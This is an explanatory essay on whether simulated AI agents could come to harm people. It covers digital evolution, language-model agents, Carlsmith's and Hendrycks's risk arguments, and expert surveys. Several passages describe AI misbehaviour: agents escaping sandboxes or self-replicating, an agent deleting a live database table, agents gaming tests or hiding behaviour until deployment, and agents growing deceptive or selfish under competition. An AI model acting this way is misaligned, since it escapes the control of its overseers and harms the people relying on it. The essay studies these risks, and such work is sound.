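# Could simulated AI agents become dangerous to people as they grow more capable?

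## What simulated agents are and where the worry comes from

A simulated agent is a program that senses and acts in a computer-made world. That world may be a patch of computer memory, a video game or a cartoon town, and the agent's actions affect nothing outside it, at least at first. Researchers build these agents for experiments they could not run on living things or real societies. The practice is almost as old as the programmable computer. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) dates the first social-science doctoral thesis to use computer simulation to about five years after the ENIAC, the first programmable computer, began operating. In 1967, the psychologist Kenneth Colby wrote that, before the computer program, psychology had no satisfactory approach to a system as complex as a neurotic patient.

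Arend Hintze (2017) considered whether agents like these could hurt people in *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI*, an essay that Scientific American reprinted from The Conversation. Hintze, then an assistant professor at Michigan State University, evolves artificial creatures in virtual worlds. He found it hard to picture how these "innocent virtual creatures" could turn into "the monsters of the future", but thought that perhaps a researcher should not avoid the question. The essay is mostly reassuring about the creatures themselves. Hintze argues that evolution weeds out errors generation by generation, so researchers can catch unintended consequences in simulation before they reach the real world.

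### Three kinds of simulated agent

Some simulated agents do little except copy themselves. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013), in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, trace these "digital organisms" back to the computer viruses of the 1980s, which spread from machine to machine but did not evolve. The most widely used system is Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, after an earlier system called Tierra had shown that such programs could evolve. An Avida organism is a short program with its own virtual processor. Its genome is a circular list of instructions from an alphabet of 26. To reproduce, the organism copies that list into new memory one instruction at a time, and occasionally a random instruction replaces the correct one. Most of these errors are harmful. A few make the offspring copy itself faster,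 and because memory and processor time are limited, its descendants crowd out the rest. Researchers can also give extra processor time to any organism that performs a calculation, such as adding two numbers, which speeds up its copying. Fortuna (2022), in *The phenotypic plasticity of an evolving digital organism*, says that Avida meets the requirements for evolution, which are replication, heritable variation and differences in fitness, meaning how many copies or descendants a variant leaves compared with others.

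Hintze's creatures must perform tasks. In one that researchers often set, blocks of different sizes fall towards the creature, which must catch the small ones and avoid the large ones. *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015) explains that a creature that reacts only to what it currently senses will fail, because it needs memory to work out a block's path and where it will land. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) shows the scale of such work, with fifty separate populations of creatures each going through 60,000 generations. Other researchers train agents for a task by rewarding them rather than breeding them. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, and OpenAI Five, which plays the battle game Dota 2, both reached superhuman strength this way.

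The newest simulated agents run on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to write more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, so that it reasons, acts, observes the result and continues without a person directing each step.

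The best-known example is a simulated town called Smallville. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) gave 25 agents a paragraph of biography each and placed them in a world resembling the computer game The Sims. They then told one agent that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. Over two days of game time, the agents passed on invitations, made new acquaintances, asked one another out and arrived at the party together at the right time, all without a script. Each agent kept a written log of its experiences, retrieved the most recent, relevant and important entries, drew broader conclusions from them, and planned its day accordingly. When the researchers removed parts of this system, the agents became less believable. *Infected Smallville* (2025) reused the town, running the 25 characters on a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, to study how the threat of disease alters their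 social life.

### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

Much of the worry about simulated agents starts from evolution, and the block-catching creature is an example of how a computer evolves something. Its controller is a Markov Brain, a small network of logic gates. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes how a genome specifies this network. The genome is a list of up to 20,000 numbers, which software reads from left to right, looking for marker pairs. For instance, 42 followed by 213 marks the start of a gate whose output is partly random. The numbers that follow set how many inputs and outputs the gate has, which parts of the brain it reads from and writes to, and the probability of each output for each input. In the *Animats* experiment, the first brains had no connections, so they could do nothing useful.

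One generation then goes like this:

1. Score. The software feeds what the creature senses into its brain, updates all the gates at once, reads off the outputs and moves the creature accordingly. It repeats this loop for a whole lifetime and scores how well the creature handled the blocks.
2. Select. The creatures with the best scores become parents.
3. Copy. The software copies the parents' genomes to make the next generation.
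4. Mutate. It changes some of the numbers at random. One change may rewire a gate, another may alter a probability, and a third may wipe out a marker so that a gate vanishes.

The process then repeats. Nobody programs the creatures with a method for catching a block, and the software doesn't need one. It only has to identify which creatures score better. Small advantages are enough because they compound. If a variant starts out as common as its rivals and leaves 1.1 copies for every one they leave, it will outnumber them nearly 14,000 to one after a hundred generations.

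Evolution keeps whatever scores well now, though, so it can get stuck. Many populations in the block-catching task stop improving at about 80% of the best possible score. They are on what biologists call a local peak, where every small change lowers the score even though a better design exists further off.

Avida differs in that its organisms copy themselves, with no separate step in which software ranks them and picks parents. Those that copy themselves faster become more numerous. The experimenter still influences which organisms succeed by designing the environment and deciding which calculations earn extra processor time.

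Training by reward works on a single agent during its lifetime, so behaviour can improve without any creature dying. Hintze and colleagues have built a version of it into some of their gates. Each of these gates stores its last few pairs of input and output. Good feedback raises the probability that the gate will give those outputs to those inputs again, and bad feedback lowers it, though never quite to zero. Both training and breeding strengthen whatever raises a score that a person chose.

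Smallville had no score of this kind, and no agent left descendants. The agents behaved like plausible townspeople because the model behind them had learned a wide range of human behaviour from its training text. They changed from day to day through their written memories. Nothing in the town selected for deceit or greed, so if an agent had shown these traits, the cause would probably have been the model's training or the biography the researchers had written for that agent. The categories can mix, however. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a harness may also adjust an agent's behaviour through reward. A researcher could also copy and select language-model agents.

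### Harm inside a simulation and harm outside it

In some Avida experiments, Fortuna and colleagues report, mutation gives an organism an instruction to attack, which it uses to kill its neighbours and take over the resources they had built up. This harms no one, unless the organisms themselves can suffer. *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, an essay on evolving programs like these, describes them as living in what amounts to "another universe", where the logic of the computer takes the place of physics. Violence in that universe provides information about how evolution works, and it endangers people only if something carries its effects into ours.

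Most simulated agents can't act outside their simulation. The block-catcher's outputs only move it about its own small world. But the same language model can be put in different harnesses. In one it moves a character around a cartoon town. In another it browses the web, writes and runs code, or assists people in medicine, logistics and finance, all of which van Duijn and colleagues count among current uses. Moving a language model from the closed world to the open one only requires a change of harness, while moving an evolved creature would be an engineering project. This is probably the biggest difference between the creatures Hintze was looking at in 2017 and the agents people have now.

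A second distinction is between capability, which is what an agent is able to do, and tendency, which is what it is inclined to do. AlphaStar has an overwhelming tendency to destroy its opponents, but it can do so only in StarCraft. An assistant with access to a hospital's computers is capable of real damage, whatever its tendencies. An agent does not become more hostile just because it becomes more capable. To harm people, an agent needs enough ability to affect the world outside the simulation and some tendency to affect it badly, whether through malice or error.

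Park and colleagues compare their agents to animated Disney characters and say that the behaviour does "not imply genuine agency". That is a sensible warning about what the agents are, but it offers less reassurance about what they might do, since a message from an agent with no real wishes still reaches its recipient.

### Early predictions and later timetables

The worry is older than language models. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design them at first, but the organisms would then reproduce and evolve into something else. The range came partly from the occasion, a symposium in honour of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who had asked the speakers where their efforts would lead in fifty to one hundred years. Farmer and Belin supported the prediction by noting that computing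 power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years. On their rough count of neurons, computers would match the human brain by about 2025, and an error of a factor of a thousand would move that date by only twenty years.

Farmer and Belin guessed that artificial life would fully emerge by the middle of the twenty-first century if a few conceptual breakthroughs came. Software was the harder part, and they thought it would need to learn from experience, write other programs and pursue goals in ill-defined settings. Language-model agents now do a fair amount of this. Farmer and Belin also predicted that artificial life would reproduce and evolve without human help, which is a separate matter from these abilities.

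They expected artificial life to arrive as simple tools, which economic and political pressure would make more sophisticated until they rivalled humans and perhaps competed with them. The danger they described did not depend on an escape from the laboratory, and they wrote that all responsible researchers kept their organisms in specialised environments with no access to the computer's operating system. They expected artificial life to change fast because designers, and later the organisms themselves, could rewrite a genome on purpose instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Military uses frightened them most, because people might agree to dismantle self-reproducing war machines and find that they could not.

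But Farmer and Belin also thought that humanity's successors might be wise and admirable, and that shunning artificial life without deeper thought would be shallow. They wrote in their abstract that the new organisms could be "the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity". They also admitted to being deliberately provocative, so the paper is better evidence of how early people began to worry than of how likely the disaster is.

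Hintze's timetable, 27 years later, was longer. In the Scientific American essay, Hintze predicted that people would have to explain to a superintelligence, a system beyond human intelligence, why it should keep them around. Hintze put this "somewhere between 50 and 250 years" away, which means 2067 at the earliest, and gave no calculation. The guess was reasonable at the time, since the creatures of 2017 could do simple navigation, make simple decisions or remember a couple of bits.

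Forecasts from inside the industry are now much shorter. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, an article in The Decoder, covers an interview in which Legg gave that estimate. By minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which would cover the whole range of human thought, up to new scientific theories and symphonies, would follow three to six years later, with superintelligence beyond that.

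Legg and Hintze are forecasting different things. But if Legg's dates are right, full AGI will arrive in the early 2030s, and Hintze's range can be right only if superintelligence then takes more than thirty years to follow. Both forecasts are personal judgements, and Legg, as a laboratory's founder, has reasons to expect success. Hintze hoped that human-level intelligence would eventually emerge from creatures evolved over many generations. Progress since 2017 has instead come largely from an approach the essay did not consider, learning from text, which produced the agents that now browse the web and write software.

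## The steps between a harmless agent and harm to people

Four conditions stand between a simulated agent and harm to people, and normally all of them have to hold:

1. Harmful behaviour arises. The agent does something that would hurt people outside the simulation.
2. The behaviour survives testing. Either the tests miss it, or the developers see it and go ahead anyway.
3. The agent gains effects outside its simulation.
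4. The damage outruns human correction. People fail to stop the agent, or to undo what it has done, in time.

How hard the last condition is to meet depends on the size of the harm. A delivery robot can knock down a pedestrian within a second, before anyone can correct it, and recalling every unit the next day would be too late to prevent that. To harm millions of people, an agent would probably have to keep acting for much longer despite everyone trying to stop it.

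### Harmful behaviour and the tests meant to catch it

The behaviour that leads to harm can be mundane. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, one of whom retold a story from social media about a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database. The expert supposed that the agent had been working through its own checklist for a larger job that a person had set. The damage to a small company might come to thousands of dollars, but the expert wrote that the same mistake by an agent with access to a government database of airline passengers would cause mayhem.

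In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems like this in advance, except in agents that deceive their testers. He considers such deception a fairly specific behaviour, because the agent has to care about what happens after the test, stand to gain from its release, and fool people who are probably watching for deception. He is less confident that developers will act on what they find, because a flawed system may be very profitable, and if one company releases it, its competitors come under pressure to do the same.

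Testing becomes harder when the agent keeps changing. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) examines systems built to keep producing new behaviour with no fixed end point. One example is Voyager, a language-model agent that explores the game Minecraft and stores the skills it picks up. A reward gives developers some idea of what an agent trained on it will do, but an open-ended system has no such fixed target. Its goals can shift as it runs, so a safety test covers only the version tested. Agents that are safe individually can also be dangerous together, because they may end up in a situation where each has to harm others even though none has harm as a goal.

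Part of this argument is true by definition. Sheth and colleagues count a system as open-ended only if an observer who has stopped learning would always find some later output harder to predict. Any system that fits this definition is therefore unpredictable, but many existing systems may not fit it, and an unpredictable output may be harmless. The warning about outdated tests applies more widely, to any agent that keeps learning after its release.

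### Five routes out of the simulation

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. An agent can come to affect the outside world in at least five ways, some of which don't require conditions that others do.

| Route | Must harmful behaviour arise in the agent? | Must it survive testing? | Must the damage outrun correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
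| A developer moves the learned behaviour into a robot or product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone hands the agent real tools and accounts | Yes | Only if someone tests it for the new job | Yes |
| The agent breaks out of its sandbox | Yes, including the attempt to get out | No, if it gets out during a test | Yes |
| Copies of the agent spread | Yes, unless a person releases them to do damage | No, if the first copy gets out during a test | Yes, but spreading makes correction harder |
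| A person misuses the agent | No, the person supplies the aim | No, though safeguards against misuse must fail | Yes |

Moving an agent's behaviour from simulation into a physical machine is a deliberate step. In the GOLEM project of 2000, researchers evolved robots' bodies and controllers together in simulation, then built the resulting robots. Any simulation leaves things out, so a flaw may show up only when the robot operates on a real floor or near people.

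Changing the harness is enough to give a language-model agent new tools, such as a password, a payment card or permission to run code. The developer may have tested the underlying model carefully, but for a different job. This is probably the most important route to harm for the agents people use now, because it requires no unusual ability from the agent and people give agents tools every day.

Breaking out is harder, because the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in the sandbox. It can do this during an evaluation, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

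An agent self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself on its own. To get the first copy onto an outside machine, it needs one of the other routes. Self-replication mainly makes the agent harder to correct, because switching off one computer no longer stops it. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many back-up copies that people could remove them all only by doing something as extreme as shutting down the internet. Whether that could happen depends on how fast copies spread compared with how fast people delete them.

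People can misuse an agent that has no faults. A perfectly obedient agent would be very useful to a criminal, and it would pass a test for bad tendencies.

### Why animal-level ability could be enough

*Robot Evolution* (Eiben, Ellers and colleagues, 2021) argues that robots that reproduce and evolve in the physical world could be dangerous without being highly intelligent. Engineers have already built early versions of the machinery for making such robots. Software mutates one robot's genome or mixes the genomes of two parents, and a 3D printer makes the body parts that the new genome specifies. Industrial robot arms then add processors, batteries, sensors and motors from a stock, and the finished robot downloads its controller.

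Such robots could do significant harm with the intelligence of an animal, according to Eiben and colleagues, because they have bodies and could act together in large numbers, as ants and wasps do. If they multiplied unchecked, they might use up the local supply of space, energy or water. Selection for a single task might also favour behaviour that helps with the task but hurts people, such as dismantling houses for the stone or cutting up car tyres for the rubber. Eiben and colleagues also warn that robots might become so much better than people at making decisions that they end up arranging human life, as a parent does for a child. Of the three dangers, only this last one would require far more than an animal's abilities.

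Developers design the process that produces robots, not the particular robot that does the damage. Eiben and colleagues call this "second order engineering". It raises an ethical difficulty because we usually hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it. Eiben and colleagues therefore want developers to build control into the process by letting robots reproduce only at a central facility, where staff could count them, test new ones before release and halt reproduction with a kill switch.

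Evolution could weaken such controls, since a variant that evades them may leave more descendants. Eiben and colleagues think it very unlikely that robots would reproduce elsewhere, and more realistic that they would stop sharing the data people use to monitor them. Values that engineers build into the first generation may also weaken in later generations, so someone would have to check every new robot for them.

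None of this is close to happening. When Eiben and colleagues wrote, no 3D printer could produce a complete working robot. A robot population that depends on a supply of batteries and processors also stops growing when people stop restocking it. Copies of a software agent, however, need only computers to run on.

### What greater capability changes

Greater capability makes some harmful behaviour less likely. An agent that understands its instructions better will delete fewer databases by accident. But it will also find more opportunities for reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of success without doing what its designers intended.

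More capable AI also makes testing easier in some ways and harder in others. Developers can use capable AI systems to search for faults, read logs and try far more situations than human testers could. But the agent being tested may be able to recognize the test and behave well until it is over.

Greater capability more consistently increases an agent's access. People give more tools and freedom to agents that do more useful work, and a skilled agent has a better chance of breaking out of a sandbox. Better defences offset some of this where people have installed them.

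Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about correction. He can imagine people containing even AI systems that steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale. Incidents like these would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans. He points out that some countries cut back nuclear power after accidents, and that people have held back from human cloning. Correction could still fail if capabilities rose so quickly that people had little time to learn from small failures, for instance because AI was doing more of the work of improving AI. It could also fail if safe systems cost more or did less than risky ones, since people would then be defending themselves with weaker tools. An agent with long-term aims might also behave well for years after its release, until it had a good chance of achieving them.

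On balance, greater capability probably raises the risk, mainly because people give more capable agents more access. Weak agents make more mistakes, but people don't put them in charge of systems such as power grids.

### A worked example

If the four conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

These four conditions are unlikely to be independent. A developer who trains agents carelessly may well also test them carelessly, hand out access freely and respond slowly when something goes wrong. Suppose half of all developers are careless, with an 80% chance of each condition, and half are careful, with a 20% chance. Each condition still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance of all four rises from about 6% to about 21%, nearly all of it from the careless half. Correlation can also lower the chance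 of all four. If an alarming test result makes people stricter about access, it may fall below 6%.

Parallel routes also raise the probability of harm. If an agent has five independent routes to effects outside its simulation, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 97%. That raises the original 6% to about 12%. It could not rise much further, because the other three conditions still have to hold, although misuse avoids that limit because a person supplies the harmful aim. The number of agents matters even more. Among twenty independent agents with a 6% chance each, the chance that at least one meets all four conditions is about 70%.

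### Carlsmith's estimate and the objections to it

Carlsmith made a calculation of this kind in April 2021, using his own judgements to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each percentage in the table assumes that everything above it has come true.

| By 2070 | Chance |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
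| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to release | 40% |
| Some released systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

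Multiplying all the rows gives about 5%. Multiplying only the first four gives about a 14% chance of the trillion dollars of damage, which Carlsmith compares to six Hurricane Katrinas. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. He never considered it precise, since using low and high guesses for each row gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Carlsmith gave the technology a 65% chance of arriving by 2070, whereas Legg's forecast implies full AGI in the early 2030s. But raising the 65% to 100% lifts the total only to about 8%, so disagreement about the total would come mostly from the later rows.

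A more basic objection is that breaking an outcome into a long chain of steps biases estimates of its probability downward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had named this the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy" in a Facebook post several years earlier. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six steps Donald Trump had to complete to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and put his overall chance at 2%. Once Trump had completed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of completing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

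Yudkowsky blamed three habits. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they imagine that the early steps have happened. If Trump won the first contests, for example, he was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed. People also forget that other paths may lead to the same outcome. And they avoid assigning very high probabilities to steps, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding more of them.

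Not everyone accepted that this was a fallacy. Yudkowsky had also criticised Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had already made each probability depend on the earlier ones, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method in use before anyone called it a trap. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

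Carlsmith had listed much the same biases in his report. He accepted that his figure was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the rows were false. He then reworked the argument with three steps and again got about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares gave those three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares also applied the same method to the chance of survival. If survival requires enough time, an easy technical problem and a competent research community, with chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving.

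Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. He also argued that some outcomes do require several things to happen, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack soon after winning the lottery. He is right about that, and the four conditions for a harmful agent mostly do have to occur together. The total probability still deserves little trust, because small changes in the estimate for each step multiply into a large change in the total. The steps are more useful for showing where people disagree. Carlsmith and Soares differ only modestly on when the technology will arrive. Most of the gap between their estimates of 5% and 77% comes from their views on how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could recover from a failure.

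### What experts said in the Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues asked experts directly for the chance of harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025 and covered 24 risks, with each expert rating only those they knew about. One risk was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", in which 125 experts claimed expertise. The average estimate of the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 was 9% if governments and companies took pragmatic measures against AI risks. That was 8 percentage points lower than if they carried on as usual, which implies about 17% without the measures.

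"Catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth row, so the ratings do not show that experts now expect the catastrophe he described sooner. The experts' figure for people using AI for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm was somewhat higher, at 21% without new measures, which fits with misuse requiring fewer conditions.

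All these ratings may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts were not proven forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as much more likely than skilled forecasters do. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI system can have goals of its own. One expected many narrow agents by 2030, each pursuing a target such as profit or the smooth running of a power grid, and thought that many smaller failures were more likely than a single disaster.

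## The argument that evolution would make agents selfish

Natural selection is one way harmful behaviour could arise without anyone wanting it. It produced cuckoos that leave their eggs for other birds to raise, and lions that kill the cubs of rival males. Several researchers argue that selection will also act on AI agents and will tend to produce agents that spread at people's expense.

### Lewontin's conditions

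In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection:

1. Variation. Members of a population differ from one another.
2. Inheritance. Offspring tend to resemble their parents.
3. Unequal reproduction. Some variants leave more offspring than others.

The list doesn't mention DNA. Darwin worked out his theory long before anyone knew what DNA did, and the central equation for how a trait evolves, which George Price published in 1970, contains no biology either:

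change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and W is the average number of copies. The first term measures selection, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures any change in the trait between parents and their copies. Anyone who can measure a trait and count copies can use the equation for finches or computer programs.

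AI models already meet the three conditions for natural selection. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and found that models in the same family resemble one another. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had passed three million models by 2026, most of them modified versions or blends of a few originals. Developers build on some of these models far more than on others. In an abstract reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development fits the minimal definition of natural selection, though they doubt that AI will become selfish.

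However, Hintze points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) that a language model that copies its own file reproduces but can't evolve, because every copy is identical. Hintze therefore built small language models that reproduce imperfectly. Each one writes out a short program, its genome, which trains a new model to write out the same program. Over three generations, 17 of 60 offspring contained copying errors, and every error broke the program. Hintze then added comments, which are copied but never run, to the genome. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake.

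So a language model can pass on mutations, at least when it is tiny. Hintze considers it currently infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. Variation in today's large systems comes mostly from people retraining models and from changes to the parts of an agent that are easy to modify, such as its instructions, memories and tools.

### How quickly a small advantage spreads

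Suppose 1% of agents have a trait that leads them to leave 5% more copies per generation than the rest. The trait might be a friendlier manner, or a tendency to become awkward to uninstall. The ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. The two groups are equal when 1.05 to the power n is 99, so:

n = ln 99 / ln 1.05 = 4.595 / 0.0488 ≈ 94 generations

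People could easily miss the early part of this rise, because only about 9% of agents have the trait after 47 generations. After 188, about 99% do. As long as the advantage lasts, the trait spreads regardless of what anyone intended.

How long 94 generations take depends on what people are copying. If a company revises its agents' instructions every week and keeps the versions that do best, 94 generations take less than two years, but if each generation is a new model and one comes out every six months, they take 47 years.

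A small advantage, such as 5% per generation, is also easy to cancel. If people delete an extra 5% of the agents with the trait each generation, the trait stops spreading, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1. The same happens if 5% of the copies lose the trait.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, applied Lewontin's conditions to the AI industry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument has five premises:

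1. There will be many different agents. Companies, armies and individuals will adapt agents to their own needs. One company may tell its agent not to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones. Developers will copy and modify existing agents, imitate them, or reuse the data that trained them.
3. Some agents will spread more than others. Customers will adopt the ones they find useful, and companies with weaker designs will copy stronger ones.
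4. Competition will make this selection hard to resist. Checking an agent's work costs time and money, so after months without a serious mistake a company will stop checking. Companies and countries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't.
5. Selection will favour selfish agents.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish. He expects selfish agents to outcompete any safe ones that some developers may build.

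By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends to be selfish. He gives several reasons to expect it. An agent that will break the law when it can get away with it has more options than one that never will. An agent entangled in a company's daily operations is more likely to survive than one the company can switch off without trouble. People reward answers they believe, which can favour an agent that tells them what they want to hear. And an agent that gains money and influence may do its owner's work better, which encourages others to adopt it.

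Evolution has also produced cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, feed blood to members of their group that have gone hungry. Hendrycks considers the mechanisms usually used to explain cooperation and doubts that they would protect people from AI. Animals return favours when each side has something to offer, but agents far more capable than people would gain little from the exchange. Animals help relatives when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the helper's loss, but people are not related to AI. Groups of cooperators can beat other groups, but AI systems might do better in groups without people, who would slow them down.

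Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent agents will be more moral. For that to keep people safe, reason would have to discover moral truths, those truths would have to be good for humans, and the agents would have to act on them. He thinks it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on all three being true.

The first three premises are easy to accept. Hendrycks extends the second to cases where nothing reproduces, and *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports this with simulations in which selection acts on units that never reproduce. But the same premises are true of web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples. Chrome spread and Internet Explorer died out mainly because users preferred a browser that worked better. The case for danger therefore depends on the last two premises.

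For the fourth, Hendrycks cites the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Language models then picked up abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. This is good evidence that competing developers will trade transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will accept an agent that works against them, since customers can more easily put up with a product they don't understand than one that acts against their interests.

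The fifth premise is partly a matter of definition. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly. Many useful machines are selfish by that standard, which makes the conclusion less surprising than it sounds. More alarming kinds of selfishness, such as deceiving an owner or resisting shutdown, would spread only if agents gained more copies from them than they lost. An agent that breaks rules has more options, but it also risks being noticed and removed. Losing an extra 5% of its copies this way would more than cancel a 5% advantage. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest for harmful behaviour that people can't see, or that they see and profit from.

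### Selection in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested whether market rules alone could change how agents behave. They gave 20 language-model agents the same hard arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new one whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

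One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over the 25 rounds. Another market had no fine for mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token, or fragment of a word, that they wrote. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Accuracy fell even though the market did not reward wrong answers, because agents do arithmetic better when they write out their working, and the market favored agents that wrote less.

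Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which the software removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant. The rewording alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse in the second market. Scheming doesn't explain it either, because the agents had no memory, got no feedback and never learned the rules. In eight of the second market's ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

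This supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can change agents in ways nobody chose, but it doesn't show that competition makes them selfish. Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits they already knew were linked, and the market that paid for accuracy produced it. A similar link between something customers pay for and something that hurts people would be dangerous, and such links may be hard to spot in advance.

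*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports behaviour closer to selfishness. In 50 scenarios with six language-model agents, agents that revised themselves under competition became more deceptive, even where honest strategies could still work. This kind of revision is more like learning than natural selection.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a broader case in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve by natural selection. They think such systems may soon emerge from existing research.

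They distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, whatever is best at persisting and spreading becomes common without anyone choosing it. Tierra, the predecessor of Avida, was a small ecosystem of this kind, and parasites evolved in it. Müller and colleagues argue that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating and deception in such conditions, even in very simple systems.

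Most evolution in AI still follows the breeder pattern. For instance, researchers use selection to improve the instructions they give to language models, and they choose the tests that determine which versions survive. Müller and colleagues believe that newer systems are moving closer to an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite the agent's code, tests the result and uses successful versions as parents for more. People still set the coding tests and supervise the experiments.

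Müller and colleagues don't think breeding is entirely safe either. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping from the farm, but breeding AI for intelligence might help it escape its developers' control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry objects that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to escape. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer in *Reply to Boudry* that testers can still miss rare failures in the systems they breed.

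### Inheriting what a parent learned

Organisms can't usually pass on what they learn. A blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built up at work. An AI model can pass on everything it has learned, because a copy of a trained model is also trained. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals evolved this way.

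AI can also combine traits from separate lineages. Developers routinely merge two models by averaging their weights, the numbers that store what each has learned. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* reports that some of these hybrids have topped performance rankings. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could identify an ability it needs to survive and then find code for it. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they compare this with the way a cancer takes over developmental programs already in its host's genome.

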